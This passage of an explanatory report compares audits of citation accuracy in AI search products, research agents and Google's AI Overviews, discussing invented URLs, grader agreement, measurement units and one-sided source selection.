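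Other results suggest that a system can do fairly well on both support and coverage. A submission called nugget-generation had a support score of 0.78, more than twice Kun-Third's. People didn't judge its coverage by hand, but a model scored all submissions by matching their answers to the edited list of facts. On that measure, nugget-generation covered 0.38 of the essential facts, about a fifth less than Kun-Third's 0.48, while no-llm-refined covered 0.12.

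### Research agents

A research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. A common test for these agents is DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-designed research tasks in 22 fields. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark automatically checks whether cited sources back the claims that cite them, and reports citation accuracy and the number of effective citations per task.

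Both numbers are useful because an agent could get perfect accuracy by citing very little. Neither number has a middle grade for partial support.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested commercial products as they stood on 27 August 2025, using 303 questions, 168 of them debate questions and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements, and GPT-5 graded whether each listed source supported each statement, yes or no. Citation accuracy is the share of citations graded yes.

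| Company or product | Search mode | Research mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot) | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Google (Gemini) | | 50.3% |

Research modes did better than ordinary search for three of the four companies that had both, but only OpenAI's did much better. An older OpenAI search mode, with GPT-4.5, scored 39.8%. You.com's other research product, ARI, scored 39.3%, well below the company's ordinary search, so a longer search doesn't guarantee better citations. The Gemini figure is uncertain because the study's text gives 40.3% and its table gives 50.3%.

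GPT-5 did the grading and gave OpenAI's search mode the lowest score in the table, which is evidence against a bias towards OpenAI's research mode. A more general concern is the accuracy of GPT-5's grades. On 100 pairs that people also checked, the correlation between its labels and theirs was 0.62. For two sets of yes-or-no labels, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can't be higher than that correlation, so agreement was moderate.

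Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that led to an error or a paywall, while the 2023 audit counted such pages as no support. If 15% of the citations from OpenAI's research mode were unusable and counted as failures, its accuracy would fall from 79% to about 67%.

The study also reports the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, which is as high as 97.5% for Perplexity's research mode. These figures may be miscalculated. For three of the seven products in the research table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The two measures are defined separately, so three such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with its reported citation accuracy of 58%. An accurate citation means that a source supports the statement, so nearly all of Perplexity's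 accurate citations would have to be on statements that the grader considered irrelevant.

#### How research agents lose their sources

A report's citations can go wrong long before the final text is written. In most research agents, one agent searches, another takes notes and an "orchestrator" puts the report together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and tries to find where each error enters.

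One study ran three of the top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, as of May 2026, on 20 of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 Mini compared sampled sentences from each component with the material that component had received. It marked each sentence as correct or as having one of four errors: the component made something up, relied on material with no citation, dropped the citation, or kept only some of the citations it needed. On 50 sentences, the method's labels matched people's 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between two people was 0.71.

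Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of those were inventions, and the rest were citation errors, where the orchestrator had a basis for the sentence but did not cite the right source.

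This helps developers because the remedies differ. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and replaced the researchers' notes with text taken directly from the sources. These changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse. However, the error rates for individual components don't show how often a final report was wrong, because a component that faithfully repeats a mistake in its input counts as correct, and some of its output never reaches the report.

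Some agents hardly cite at all. In *DREAM* (2026), the open-source agent Smolagents Open Deep Research, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.78 for citation integrity and Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.03, mainly because they rarely connected claims to particular sources. Yet Smolagents had the best overall scores of the three agents tested for factuality, writing and coverage of key information. Like YouChat in 2023, it could produce an answer that looked good but that readers had little means of checking.

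#### Links to pages that may never have existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, ran a simpler test, checking whether each web address opened. If it didn't, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If there was a copy, the page had probably existed and gone offline; if not, the address was probably invented, though the archive doesn't save every page.

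Across ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5% and 18% of cited URLs failed to open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent URLs more often than models that do a single search (10.7% compared with 4.8%).

That conclusion relies on pooling two agents with very different rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. The evidence shows a serious problem in one agent, which isn't enough to conclude that research agents in general have it.

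The problem also seems fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of addresses that clearly didn't work fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, these rates don't include citations to real pages that fail to support the claim.

### Google's AI Overviews

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews appear to reach very different conclusions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims was unsupported. The AI startup Oumi found that most correct answers were not fully supported by their links.

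*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Oumi captured each Overview, downloaded the cited pages, and used its own model, HallOumi++, to check every sentence of the Overview against them. GPT-5 judged whether the answer was correct. People checked both models' accuracy by hand, and Oumi used those checks in its estimates.

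Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the share of AI Overviews that were correct rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully back rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures imply that the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully backed fell from about 54% to 40%.

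The audits disagree much less than their figures of "one in nine" and "56%" make it seem, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole answers. An answer fails Oumi's test if any part of it lacks support. Suppose one claim in nine is unsupported, independently of the others. Then an answer with *k* claims has full support with probability (8/9)^*k*, so 38% of answers with four claims would fail, as would 56% of those with seven.

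This also means that Oumi's figures could have risen from 37% to 56% just because Overviews got longer, without any change in how often a claim had support. The citations may also have got worse. The average number of claims in each Overview would help show whether length explains the rise.

### Which figures can be compared

The table lists what each study of commercial products or research agents graded and how.

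| Study | Products and date | Unit | Labels | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | A sentence with each citation, or with all of them | Full, partial or no support; yes or no for joint support | People |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Search and research modes, August 2025 | A statement and a source | Yes or no | GPT-5 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research agents, 2026 | A sentence and the component's input | Correct, or one of four errors | GPT-5 Mini |
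| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents | A web address | Working, offline, or probably invented | A program |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, October and February | A whole answer, from checks on its sentences | Fully backed or not | HallOumi++ |

No two rows use the same unit, labels and grader. For example, Perplexity's citation precision was 72.7% in 2023 and its search mode scored 49.0% in 2025, but we can't tell from these scores whether the product got better or worse. People graded whole sentences in 2023 and gave credit for some partial support, while GPT-5 graded smaller statements in 2025 with no middle grade. The questions also changed. More than half of the 2025 questions were debate questions, and Perplexity's precision on debate questions was already only 68.4% in 2023.

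About 89% of claims in AI Overviews were supported, and 79% of citations in OpenAI's research mode were accurate. The first figure counts claims and the second counts citations, so they don't show that AI Overviews cite better. If only one of a claim's three citations supports it, the claim counts as supported but two of the citations count as inaccurate.

Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because every product was tested with the same questions and grader. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI's research mode had more accurate citations than its search mode in August 2025, and that Bing Chat had the best citation precision of four systems in early 2023. Even within a study, though, an automatic grader may be more lenient with some systems than with others. Researchers would need to repeat the 2023 audit on current products, using the same queries, the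 same guidelines and human graders, to find out whether AI search has improved since then.

### What full support would leave open

Suppose that every citation fully supported its sentence. A reader could still have good reasons not to trust the answer.

The cited source might itself be poor. The Decoder reports that of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Reddit made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations on questions written by experts in 32 fields, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. A Reddit post is a weak source for a medical question, though it may be the best source on what it is like to own a certain car.

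However, a citation to Facebook isn't strong evidence that an answer is wrong, since Facebook appeared in 5% of the correct answers in Oumi's test and 7% of the incorrect ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also concludes that the Overviews cite credible sources. The two findings can both hold if the questions differed, or if most sources are good and a few popular sites are not. Some audits now measure source quality separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health questions, tests whether the sources are credible, whether they support the statements, and whether the answers are accurate.

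An answer can also rely on good sources that all take the same side. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* with 200 questions from systematic reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. Each question had about 16 candidate studies, and a language model chose what to read over four rounds of searching. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly.

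The researchers kept the candidate studies the same but changed their order. When supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the model read changed by 0.24. A report based on either selection could cite every study correctly, so a grader who checked its citations would find nothing wrong. The experiment measured which studies the models read, not what a finished report concluded, so the effect on readers could be smaller. Xiao and colleagues can partly correct for the bias, but only when they know all the candidate studies, which nobody does on the open web.

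Commercial products often give one-sided answers too. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for each side. By this test, 54.7% of the answers from OpenAI's research mode and 94.8% of those from Copilot's were one-sided. You.com's ARI gave no one-sided answers, although its citations were among the least accurate. The wording of the questions may partly explain these results. An answer to "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" can give only one side and still do what the user asked. But a user who already leans that way would benefit most from seeing the other side.

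Finally, the reader may never open a citation. The audit suggests how such a reader would judge an answer, because the graders rated usefulness before they saw the citations. They rated YouChat highest, although it was by far the worst at supporting its claims with citations, and they apparently couldn't tell this from the text of its answers.

There is less evidence on how often people click citations. Webb mentions a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026. The drop is consistent with people reading only the AI answer, but visits can fall for other reasons, and the figure doesn't count clicks on citations. *Does the Citation Matter?* also cites a systematic review suggesting that people find health misinformation more credible when AI writes it than when a person does.

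Full support would still help readers who don't click, because the answer would at least match its sources. They would get accurate information when the cited pages were reliable. But if a page was satire, or the only one of 16 studies to reach its conclusion, the answer would repeat its claims, and these readers would be no more likely to notice the problem.
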